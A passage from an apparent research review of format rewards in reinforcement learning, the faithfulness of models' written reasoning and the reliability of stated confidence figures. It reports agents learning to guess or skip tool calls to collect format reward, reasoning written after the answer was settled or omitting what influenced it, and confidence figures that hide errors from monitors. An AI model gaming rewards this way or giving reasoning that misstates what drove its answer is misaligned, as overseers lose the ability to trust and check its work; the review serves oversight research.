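| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |

The main model's gap of 1.4 points is small for what Xin and colleagues call a significant divergence, since one of the AIME's 30 problems moves the average by 1.1 points. The difference is much clearer for the Llama and Mistral models, which got only about half of the available gain from format. The 85% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as a general law of reinforcement learning.

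The models do not seem to have learned much new mathematics from either reward. When Xin and colleagues gave the untrained 7B model 64 attempts at each MATH500 problem, it solved 94.0% of them at least once. After training on correctness it solved 94.4%, and after training on format 94.0%. Training made the model more likely to produce a right answer on the first attempt. Adding a reward for responses of moderate length raised the 7B model's average to 56.8%, higher than training on correctness did. On the Llama and Mistral models, the correctness reward still gave better results.

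The earlier training data for some Qwen models may have included older test problems. On three other tests that Xin and colleagues considered free of this contamination, the format reward still raised the 7B model's average score from 5.2% to 14.6%, while the correctness reward raised it to 16.3%.

### Was the grader missing right answers?

A model that solves a math problem but doesn't put its final answer in the required box gets no credit. If training only taught it to add the box, its score would rise even though it had not improved at mathematics.

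Xin and colleagues report enough data for a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy gain came from better formatting. In a separate test on MATH500, where the model sampled its answers instead of always picking the most likely token, the untrained 7B model's responses were well formed 87.3% of the time and right 61.7% of the time. Training on format raised these figures to 96.3% and 70.1%, and training on correctness raised them to 95.0% and 74.0%. Assuming that a malformed response never counted as right, accuracy among the well-formed responses rose from 70.7% to 72.8% with the format reward and to 77.9% with the correctness reward. So about 6 of the 8 points gained with the format reward came from more responses being well formed, and 2 came from well-formed responses being right more often. With the correctness reward, about 5 of the 12 points came from the first source and 7 from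 the second.

The main results come from generating text by always choosing the most likely token, and the same untrained model scored only 50.8% on MATH500 that way. Part of the main reported gain therefore depends on a way of generating text that worked poorly for the untrained model.

We can't tell from the estimate whether the malformed responses contained right answers that the grader missed. Du and colleagues found that many did for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They graded its responses twice, once requiring the answer to be in the wrapper the model was trained to use and once accepting it anywhere. Over 600 steps, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. On one problem about DVDs, the untrained model worked out the right answer, 7, but failed the strict grading because it left out the tags. The trained model did essentially the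 same arithmetic and included them.

In the same experiment, the researchers took the untrained model and amplified the features that training had strengthened. Its strict accuracy rose to a peak of 19.2%, about the same as after training, and it used the wrapper in 60.0% of its answers, up from 9.2%. Adding random directions of the same kind did not produce this peak.

Longer training did improve the model's maths. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%. Strict accuracy was also 40.8%, since the model now used the wrapper 98.3% of the time. If the model had learned to use the wrapper this often without getting better at maths, strict accuracy would have been about 29.5%. So roughly two-thirds of the rise in strict accuracy came from format and the rest from better answers.

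In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a different result with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions. They trained it on copies of a single algebra problem. A format reward, given for any answer that the grader could parse, raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 65.4% and its average over six maths tests from 17.6% to 29.2%. Rewarding correct answers instead added a further 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on average. With the format reward, training on 1,209 problems instead of one made little difference to the scores, which makes sense if the model was learning the same thing from each problem.

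Before training, this model boxed its answer only about 60% of the time, but the responses without a box hardly ever contained a right answer. When Wang and colleagues had another model judge the responses without regard to the box, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as with the original grader. After 60 steps of training on correctness, it scored 69.8% with the grader and 70.6% with the judge, so in that run the model was reaching right answers it had not reached before. Wang and colleagues did not publish the same check for the run trained on format alone.

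A likely explanation is that a base model often fails to finish. Xin and colleagues saw a lot of repeated text early in training, including one box after another, and most of it disappeared within 15 steps. A reward for one valid box would teach such a model to stop and commit to an answer, as well as how to present it. The model that Du and colleagues studied had already had instruction training and usually finished in its own way, so it mostly had to learn the required format.

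The format reward may not explain all of the improvement either. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model for 20 steps with no reward, only a term that encourages more varied output, and it reached 63.4% on MATH500. They suspect this also worked by fixing the format. If so, the base model formatted its answers so poorly that almost any training helped.

Models that already follow instructions have less to gain from a format-only reward. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tested one on six such models while developing RENT, which rewards a model for being confident. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but half the gains were under 2.5 points. Gains on GSM8K ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points. The largest gain overall, 11.5 points, was on a set of graduate-level science questions. Except on GSM8K, the models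 were trained and tested on the same questions.

For one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried assigning rewards by coin flip. The model's average over the five benchmarks rose from 50.2% before training to 52.8% with either the format reward or the random one. This suggests that the small gain was not specific to rewarding format.

All of these experiments measure whether the final answer is right, but none checks whether the working above it is honest or produced the answer. In one long run by Du and colleagues, the model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because it had learned to write only the tagged answer. It still wrote out full solutions to problems it hadn't seen. A monitor that checked the answers on the training problems would have found them well formed and usually right, with no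 working to read.

### How a format reward can teach guessing

Boxing the answer to a maths problem doesn't make the problem harder to solve, but every tool call is another chance to make a formatting mistake.

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FrameThinker*, trained a model to answer questions about long videos. In each turn, the model writes a thought in one pair of tags and an action in another. It can request frames from part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or give its final answer. When the researchers included a format reward, the model's use of actions fell rapidly early in training. They published no accuracy figures for this comparison, so it doesn't show how the change affected accuracy.

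They attribute this to the model finding a safe way to earn points. If it answers immediately, even at random, it is almost sure to get the format right. If it looks at the video first, it risks producing a malformed action and getting no reward.

Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a guess is right 25% of the time, as on a four-option question, and is always well formed. An attempt that uses tools is well formed 60% of the time, and right in 60% of those cases, so it succeeds 36% of the time overall. A malformed attempt earns nothing. The average reward for each approach is then:

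| Reward | Guess | Attempt with tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus 1 for format | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus 0.2 for format | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus 1 for format only if the answer is right | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Using the tools is the better way to answer the question, but guessing earns more reward when the format reward is 1. With these numbers, the same is true for any format reward above 0.275. A 60% rate is not unusually low, since a model that gets each action right 95% of the time completes ten actions without an error in only about 60% of its attempts.

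Whether the reward favours tool use depends on how skilled the model already is. With a format reward of 1, using tools yields more reward than guessing only once about 78% of the attempts are well formed. The model would eventually reach that rate with practice, but it gets no practice if it stops using tools early.

A second agent did end up less accurate with a format reward. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer pairs of questions by searching, with its notes, search queries and answers in separate tags. It could score up to 2 points per pair. When wrong tags were penalized by 1 point and ended the agent's turn, it learned faster but finished with an average score of 0.466, compared with 0.709 without the penalty. Zhou and colleagues used PPO, a relative of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second model instead of a group average, so the problem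 is not limited to GRPO. They suggest that the penalty discouraged the agent from exploring, although they did not test this separately.

Even without the penalty, the agent made far fewer searches from about step 150, while its reward continued to rise. Zhou and colleagues think it may have been avoiding formatting errors, which could still keep it from reaching the answer. After step 200 it searched more again, and its reward rose faster.

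When an agent skips its searches, it becomes harder to oversee as well as less accurate, since the log contains fewer tool calls to compare with its answer. But neither He et al. nor Zhou et al. measured whether the agents described their work truthfully.

### Is a separate format reward worth keeping?

He and colleagues removed the format reward. Their software already ends an attempt when it can't read an action, so a model that writes a malformed action can't get the reward for a right answer. *InftyThink+* (2026) makes the same argument for a system in which a model reasons in rounds and passes a summary from each round to the next. If the software can't find the summary, the process stops and the model gets little or no reward. A separate format reward would be largely redundant, and it might push training towards matching the template.

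Verma describes how a separate format reward can fail even without tools. The format score climbs to 1 while accuracy stays at zero, but the run looks healthy because the total reward is rising. Practitioners report this so often that many take it for a bug. Verma proposes multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them, so that correct formatting is rewarded only when the answer is right. In the example above, giving the bonus only for correct answers makes using the tools the better choice again.

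But a gated reward still works only if the model is sometimes right to begin with. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they all get a reward of 0, and the model learns neither format nor substance from them.

One way around this is to teach the format before reinforcement learning starts. He et al. first trained their model to imitate 2,392 examples of correctly written actions. But imitation can make a model less accurate. When Xin et al. trained the 7B model on reference solutions, its responses were well formed only slightly more often than before, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.7% to 51.3%. Training it on its own well-formed responses, whether right or wrong, worked about as well as the format reward and brought accuracy to 71.3%.

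Other researchers recommend keeping the format reward. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a method for training maths models on varied prompts, often got its best results by simply adding a format reward to the correctness reward. More elaborate rules did worse. One, which required fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer to stop the model from rambling, could make training collapse early. *SSRL* (2025), which trains a model to answer search questions from its own knowledge, also found that a format reward helped. *Audio-R1* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, still adds a weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in their tags, much as DeepSeek did.

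As a compromise, *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount, less than 1, from the reward of any malformed response, so a right answer in the wrong format still earns a smaller reward. In GRPO this is the same as adding a small format reward, because subtracting a constant from every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The penalty also preserves some training signal when every answer is wrong. Whether it encourages guessing depends on its size.

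*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, adds a penalty for failed format checks to its forecasting score and proves that this need not lower the best result a model can reach. The penalty is always zero or negative, so the training score can't exceed the forecasting score. If a model makes the best possible forecasts and passes every check, it incurs no penalty, and no other behavior can score higher in training. The proof assumes that a model can do both. It covers only the best possible outcome, and *AlphaBet* notes that the training score can improve along the way without the forecasts improving.

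The invented guessing example satisfies the proof's conditions, yet training still goes wrong. A model that never made a formatting mistake would get a reward of 1.60 by using the tools and 1.25 by guessing, so using the tools is the best policy even with the full format reward. But a model at the start of training gets only 0.96 by using the tools.

The disagreement may therefore come from differences between the tasks. In a maths problem with a single answer, following the format takes the model almost no extra work, and a small format reward is an easy way to get training started. In a task with many tool calls, the easiest way to improve the format score is to make fewer calls. The maths and agent experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, and none of them varied only the number of calls. A developer who keeps the format reward can at least plot format, accuracy and tool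 calls separately, because an agent that has learned to guess can look like it is improving when only the total reward is plotted.

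## Does a required reasoning section show how the answer was reached?

A monitor that reads only the text can't tell whether the reasoning produced the answer, so researchers estimate when the model's answer became fixed and compare that with when the text reaches it. If the answer was fixed at the second sentence and the next thirty sentences compare options, most of the section had no effect on the answer, even if it looks sensible.

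Most of this research uses either the thinking text of open-weight reasoning models or reasoning that models write before the answer in response to a prompt. None of the experiments below compares a required reasoning field with free text, so they show what reasoning text can reveal in general, but not whether requiring it changes anything.

### How to find out when a model has settled

The simplest method is to force an early answer. Researchers cut the reasoning off at several points, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" each time, and see what the model writes. If every cut from sentence 5 onward gives the same answer as the full 40 sentences, the model did not need sentences 6 to 40 to reach it.

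Researchers can avoid the interruption by using a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally for each token. They collect activations from many responses, train the probe to predict the final answer, and test it on new responses. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using it.

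A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the same conversion to a middle layer's output. This gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared both methods with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the reasoning so far and had to name the answer the model had reached or reply that it couldn't tell yet. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions take several steps.

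On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

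On the science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the reasoning went on, with a score of 0 meaning the same rate. R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its internal state.

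They also found evidence that some of the visible deliberation is real. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. These responses contained 2.0 instances of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. In one response, the realisation that the question concerned Python 3 appeared at step 38, and the probe's prediction shifted at about the same time.

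*Reasoning Theater* goes further than these rates support when it describes changes of mind as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. If all the responses were equally long, about a quarter of the changes of mind would be in the confident ones. The timing within a response was also inconsistent. On recall questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after an internal shift as at other times, but GPT-OSS tended to write the change of mind before the shift, and the pattern depended on the length of the window the researchers used. So a "wait" in a reasoning section is some evidence that the model was unsure, but it doesn't reliably mark when the model changed its answer.

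Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dropped every response in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, then forced an answer after each sentence of the remaining responses. This excluded easy questions, where padding would be unsurprising. The models still tended to settle on an answer around the middle of the text, and the change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's answers to competition maths problems, the sentence that most raised the model's confidence typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next most important sentence.

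How early a model settled on its answer depended mainly on which model it was. Gemma-4-26B often settled after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Boppana and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of the question. Both may matter, and we can't assume that the share of reasoning a monitor can trust in one model is the same in another.

Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about problems from the 2025 AIME. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the settling point, the model gave its original answer 95% of the time. When they altered 20% of the numbers before that point and cut off the rest, it did so only 61% of the time. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model still had all of its correct early work when the later numbers were altered. When they altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of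 cases, so the later text sometimes affected the answer.

### What the 61.9% figure measures

In the broadest measurement, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens to find the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as settled on that answer if the probability was above 0.3. A program separately checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed if the model had both settled on the answer and written it, or had done neither.

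They agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied much more between benchmarks than between models. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, but 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which involves finding a path through a graph.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types and classed 58.0% as confabulated steps, which they interpret as text written after the answer had settled. But a mismatch counts as a confabulated step whenever the probability changes by less than 0.02, even if the probability is low. The type could therefore include steps where the text had already given the answer and the lens hadn't yet detected it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the recall benchmark, the answer did tend to appear in the text first. In a check of 1,704 confabulated steps, out of roughly 100,000, the average probability was 0.851 and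 the settled answer never changed, so the interpretation fits that sample. The full 58.0% probably includes some steps where the answer appeared in the text first.

To test whether the model was using this text, Li and colleagues took 1,733 responses, replaced one confabulated step in each with equally long text from a different response, left the rest unchanged, and had the model answer again. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby or random step instead lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so a single ordinary step also had little effect, though more than a confabulated one.

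The effect varied widely between tasks. The replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, where each step depends closely on the last, but raised it by 9.7 points on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects. A developer who deleted all such text because of the average effect would make some answers worse.

The measure also makes a model look undecided when it is heading confidently for a wrong answer, because it tracks only the correct one. It may miss an answer that takes several tokens to write. The average barely moved when Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, so the choice of 0.3 makes little difference.

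The measure concerns timing rather than truth, so a section could match the model's internal state at every step and still contain a false argument. Li and colleagues also report that agreement was lowest where reasoning improved accuracy most. That would be bad for oversight, but the correlation disappears when the ProsQA dataset is excluded.

### A readable answer is not always a decision

One of Li and colleagues' own examples shows how an internal reading can mislead. Qwen2.5-14B was solving for the minimum value of an expression. When it wrote an inequality that gives the answer, 16, the lens put the probability of that answer at zero. In the next step the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability jumped to 1. The model had already written the inference by then, so the lens had apparently detected the word it was about to write.

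Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this possibility in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and recorded its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, in responses that had not yet named the right one. From these activations, they trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against about 23% by chance. The second was right 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 19%. The final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer and 85.7% one token before.

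This doesn't overturn *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far, a setup much closer to that of Boppana and colleagues. In that test, the final answer was far easier to read than the next mention. The model, the task and the probe all changed at once, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Boppana and colleagues also found much the same pattern with forced answers, which do not depend on what the model was about to write next.

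A probe's result also depends on where in the reasoning it is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decide not to act, found that a probe predicted the decision only weakly through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, scoring 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. At the end it scored 0.976. A probe at the end may be detecting what the model has just written, so its agreement with the stated reason is weak evidence that the reason came first.

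An answer that researchers can read early in a model's reasoning may also change later. In arithmetic experiments, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer a model would give if interrupted changed a good deal and usually became reliably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

The best evidence that an early answer can shape the reasoning comes from changing that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. The prompt required the model to explain its thinking and then answer in a fixed format, so this is one of the closest tests of a required reasoning section. A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with scores of 0.81 to 1.00 on three tasks. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth,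 logical deduction, where most of the models benefited from reasoning.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, more often than an equally large push in a random direction did, and the reasoning changed to match. In one response, the model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. A fact check would catch the false claim about Messi, but a monitor would have to follow the logic to catch the invalid conclusions. The same push rarely worked on a reasoning model, so these results may not carry over to current systems.

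Even in the small models, the early answer was not final. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the probe's predictions were nearly perfect, yet inserting flawed reasoning flipped more than half of the answers for every model. The reasoning therefore affected the answers even though the models didn't need it.

### Why late reasoning can still be a good justification

People often reach an answer first and work out the argument afterwards. A mathematician may be sure that a theorem is true long before finding the proof, and this doesn't make the proof any less sound.

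Li and colleagues give a similar example. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was asked which of five runners had the greatest average speed. After the first step, it gave the right answer, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97. It then took ten more steps to work out the speeds, all correctly. By their measure, these steps came after the decision, but readers can still use them to check whether Evelyn was fastest.

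In another example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option on a physics question a probability of at least 0.89 throughout, but its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58. The model then wrote that its result matched none of the options, so the text did not even justify the answer the lens had picked up. A reader can find this mistake by redoing the calculation, without access to the activations.

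Later text can also serve as a check, but it doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 40 graduate-level science questions rose from 10% to 62.5%. The same prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87.5% to 65% on PrOntoQA, where the model had tended to commit strongly.

The value of reasoning that the agent comes up with after reaching its answer therefore depends on what the overseer needs to know. An engineer who needs to confirm a fault in file 4 can still use the explanation if it is correct. An auditor who wants to know whether a remark by the senior engineer swayed the agent needs a causal test, because the explanation can't show that.

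### Legibility and coverage

Developers also need an easier way to tell whether reasoning is still worth reading. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed having another model score the reasoning from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text unaided, in the language of the prompt. Coverage measures whether the text includes all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

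| Reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and works through it in English | 4 | 4 |
| Does the same in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but never mentions the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Takes the square root of 25 without explaining where the 25 came from | 4 | 2 |
| Works through the theorem, rejects it for an invented law, and gets 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

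Empty or generic text that passes a form check would score little or nothing for coverage. In tests, scrambling the language of the reasoning lowered its legibility score, and deleting important steps lowered its coverage score.

Emmons and colleagues scored the thinking text of five models on hard benchmarks, counting only the questions each model answered correctly. Converted to percentages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scores were 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage. Qwen3 235B scored lowest, at 97.3% and 95.3%. In some lapses, a model guessed a crucial step and hid the guess, or gave a final answer that didn't appear in its reasoning. Excluding wrong answers keeps a model's confusion from lowering its score, but it also means the results don't cover reasoning that led to wrong answers, which is often what an overseer most needs to read.

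A high score doesn't show that the reasoning guided the answer, and Emmons and colleagues say they are not measuring this. The last row of the table gets full marks because it contains the necessary argument, even though the model claims to have abandoned it. The ten steps about Evelyn's speed would presumably score very well too. GPT-OSS 120B scored 96.7% for coverage on a set of hard tasks that included GPQA, the science benchmark on which Boppana and colleagues could partly read its answers ahead of the text. On multiple-choice questions, a model that says it guessed at random also gets full coverage, whether or not it did.

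### When reading the reasoning helps a monitor

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can't always rely on a model's written reasoning, even when the model needs to write it out to reach the answer. Many researchers have hoped that hard tasks would make this reasoning reliable, arguing that if the model needs the text to reach the answer, the text can't be a story made up afterwards.

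They had models diagnose thyroid disease from patient records, then removed one attribute, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still gave the right diagnosis. This gives a minimum for how often the attribute mattered:

minimum share of right answers influenced = (rate with the attribute − rate without it) ÷ rate with the attribute

Suppose a model diagnoses correctly 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it (invented figures). Then sex influenced at least 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%, of the correct answers. If only 1% of the correct answers mention sex as a reason, the reasoning is leaving out a cause. The calculation assumes that including sex doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis by other routes. It also can't identify which answers sex influenced.

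Bürger and colleagues applied this to cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. Even in these cases, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical attribute at least 24%, and the models almost never mentioned either. Sex may well be medically relevant to a thyroid diagnosis, but a doctor reading the reasoning would not learn that it had influenced the answer.

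This can happen because a model may need the text for one part of a task and not for another. It might have to convert the laboratory values step by step, while the patient's sex affects the result without needing to be written out. An agent might need to write out its reasoning to trace a fault through file 4, but not to decide whether to report it based on the senior engineer's remark. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the behavior being monitored requires many consecutive steps of thought, but they did not test this. If they are right, a reasoning section is more likely to expose an elaborate plan to hide skipped files than a slight bias about which files look suspicious.

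The monitor also has to read the model's thinking text, not just its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model acknowledged a hint's influence in its thinking text, it did not do so in its answer text. A required reasoning field is part of the answer text on such models, so it may well leave out the same things, and an overseer who can see only the field has no way to notice.

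The information must also be in a form the monitor can use. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a model trained to keep its reasoning short can drop details that the monitor needs but the task doesn't. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which readers predicted whether an answer was correct. How much seeing the reasoning helped them depended substantially on how strong they were and whether they could see the prompt. A result from one monitor therefore may not hold for a weaker one, or for one that sees only the extracted field.

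Some of these conditions are getting harder to meet. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning and was better at controlling what its reasoning contained. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators, but none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reports all five.

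One of those indicators is how much better a monitor does when it sees the model's reasoning as well as its actions. For an overseer with a good log of tool calls, this is the most practical test of a reasoning section. If a monitor that reads the section and the log catches no more skipped files than one that reads only the log, the section is not helping with that task, even if it is clear. A shrinking gap can also mean that monitoring of actions has improved, so the overseer needs to track both detection rates and the difference between them.

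## Does a required confidence figure tell right answers from wrong ones?

An overseer can test a model's confidence figures without looking inside the model. This requires a few hundred answers, the figure the model gave with each one, and a record of which answers were right. The figures fail the test if they are too high or too low overall, or if they are no lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

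### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures are calibrated if 70% of the answers marked 0.7 are right, 90% of those marked 0.9 are right, and so on. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, gets 70 right, and marks every one 0.7. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An overseer with time to check 30 answers might as well pick them at random, and would find about 9 of the 30 errors. Suppose another model also gets 70 right but marks the right answers 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.85. This model is badly calibrated, because none of the answers marked 0.85 are right. But an overseer who has noticed the pattern can find all 30 errors by checking the answers marked 0.85.

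Poor calibration is therefore the easier problem to fix, since the overseer can use past results to work out how often answers marked 0.85 are right. If 100 answers all carry the same figure, the overseer can't use it to tell which of them are right. "No post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted," writes Cacioli (2026) in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*.

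Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This calibration error is 0 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for the first model, the same as guessing, and 1 for the second.

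The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The two models score 0.21 and 0.22, so the Brier score alone would not show that only one of them helps an overseer find errors.

### High figures for right and wrong answers alike

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer maths problems ten times each and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the confidence figures were below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as right ones. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, got only 59.3% of answers right across eight maths benchmarks. Its Brier score was 0.332, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 0.5 every time.

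Cacioli found the same clustering on 524 trivia questions. Across seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, an average of 91.7% of the confidence figures were 95 or higher out of 100, and two models never gave a figure below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but it depended on the few answers that weren't at the top of the scale.

Replacing the number with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", made the results worse, and five of the seven models got less than 5% of the questions right. This may be because the prompt, as printed, asks for a rating of "the answer above" without first asking for an answer. Either way, a badly worded confidence section can make the answers themselves less accurate.

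*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, compared constrained decoding with free text. Average confidence was 98.8 with the constraint and about 99 without it, so the constraint didn't cause the high confidence. On factual questions, the confidence figure separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.471). Of all the answers, 67.9% were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80.

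Larger models vary more. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a very hard test that requires a confidence figure with every answer. In August 2025, its leaderboard showed calibration errors between 34 and 89 points out of 100 (on a slightly different measure). Some newer models are still overconfident on easier questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time, with nearly every figure at 90 or above. Claude Fable 5 gave more varied figures and was close to calibrated, though it became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6's figures were too low on average, but they clearly separated right answers from wrong ones.

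When the task changes, a model can also stay calibrated but get much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports three sets of results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the AUROC was 0.851 and the calibration error was 0.025. In the other two, the AUROC fell to 0.696 and 0.670, but the calibration error was still only 0.059 and 0.075, so an overseer who tracked only calibration would have seen little change.

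### Where the figure comes from

Gemma 3 27B, whose confidence figures had an AUROC of 0.71, seems to assess its answer right after writing it and to use that assessment when it writes the figure. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took the model's activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same place after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence answers did not have this effect. This is evidence against the idea that the model only imitates how confident people write.

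In smaller models, at least, much of the internal information about whether an answer is right doesn't reach the stated confidence figure. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on activations recorded while Qwen2.5-7B was only answering questions. The probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got each question right over 50 attempts. But the direction in activation space that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that tracked stated confidence.

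Asking for an answer and a confidence figure together seemed to make this worse, which is a concern for any template that requires both in the same output. The two directions were weakly aligned when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, with a similarity of up to 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1, but opposed when it did both together, with a similarity as low as −0.63. These extremes come from different layers, so the shift within a single layer may be smaller.

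Token probabilities, which the model computes anyway, can also separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence figure it writes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across four models, and confidence based on token probabilities had 0.63 to 0.75.

### A reward for honest probabilities

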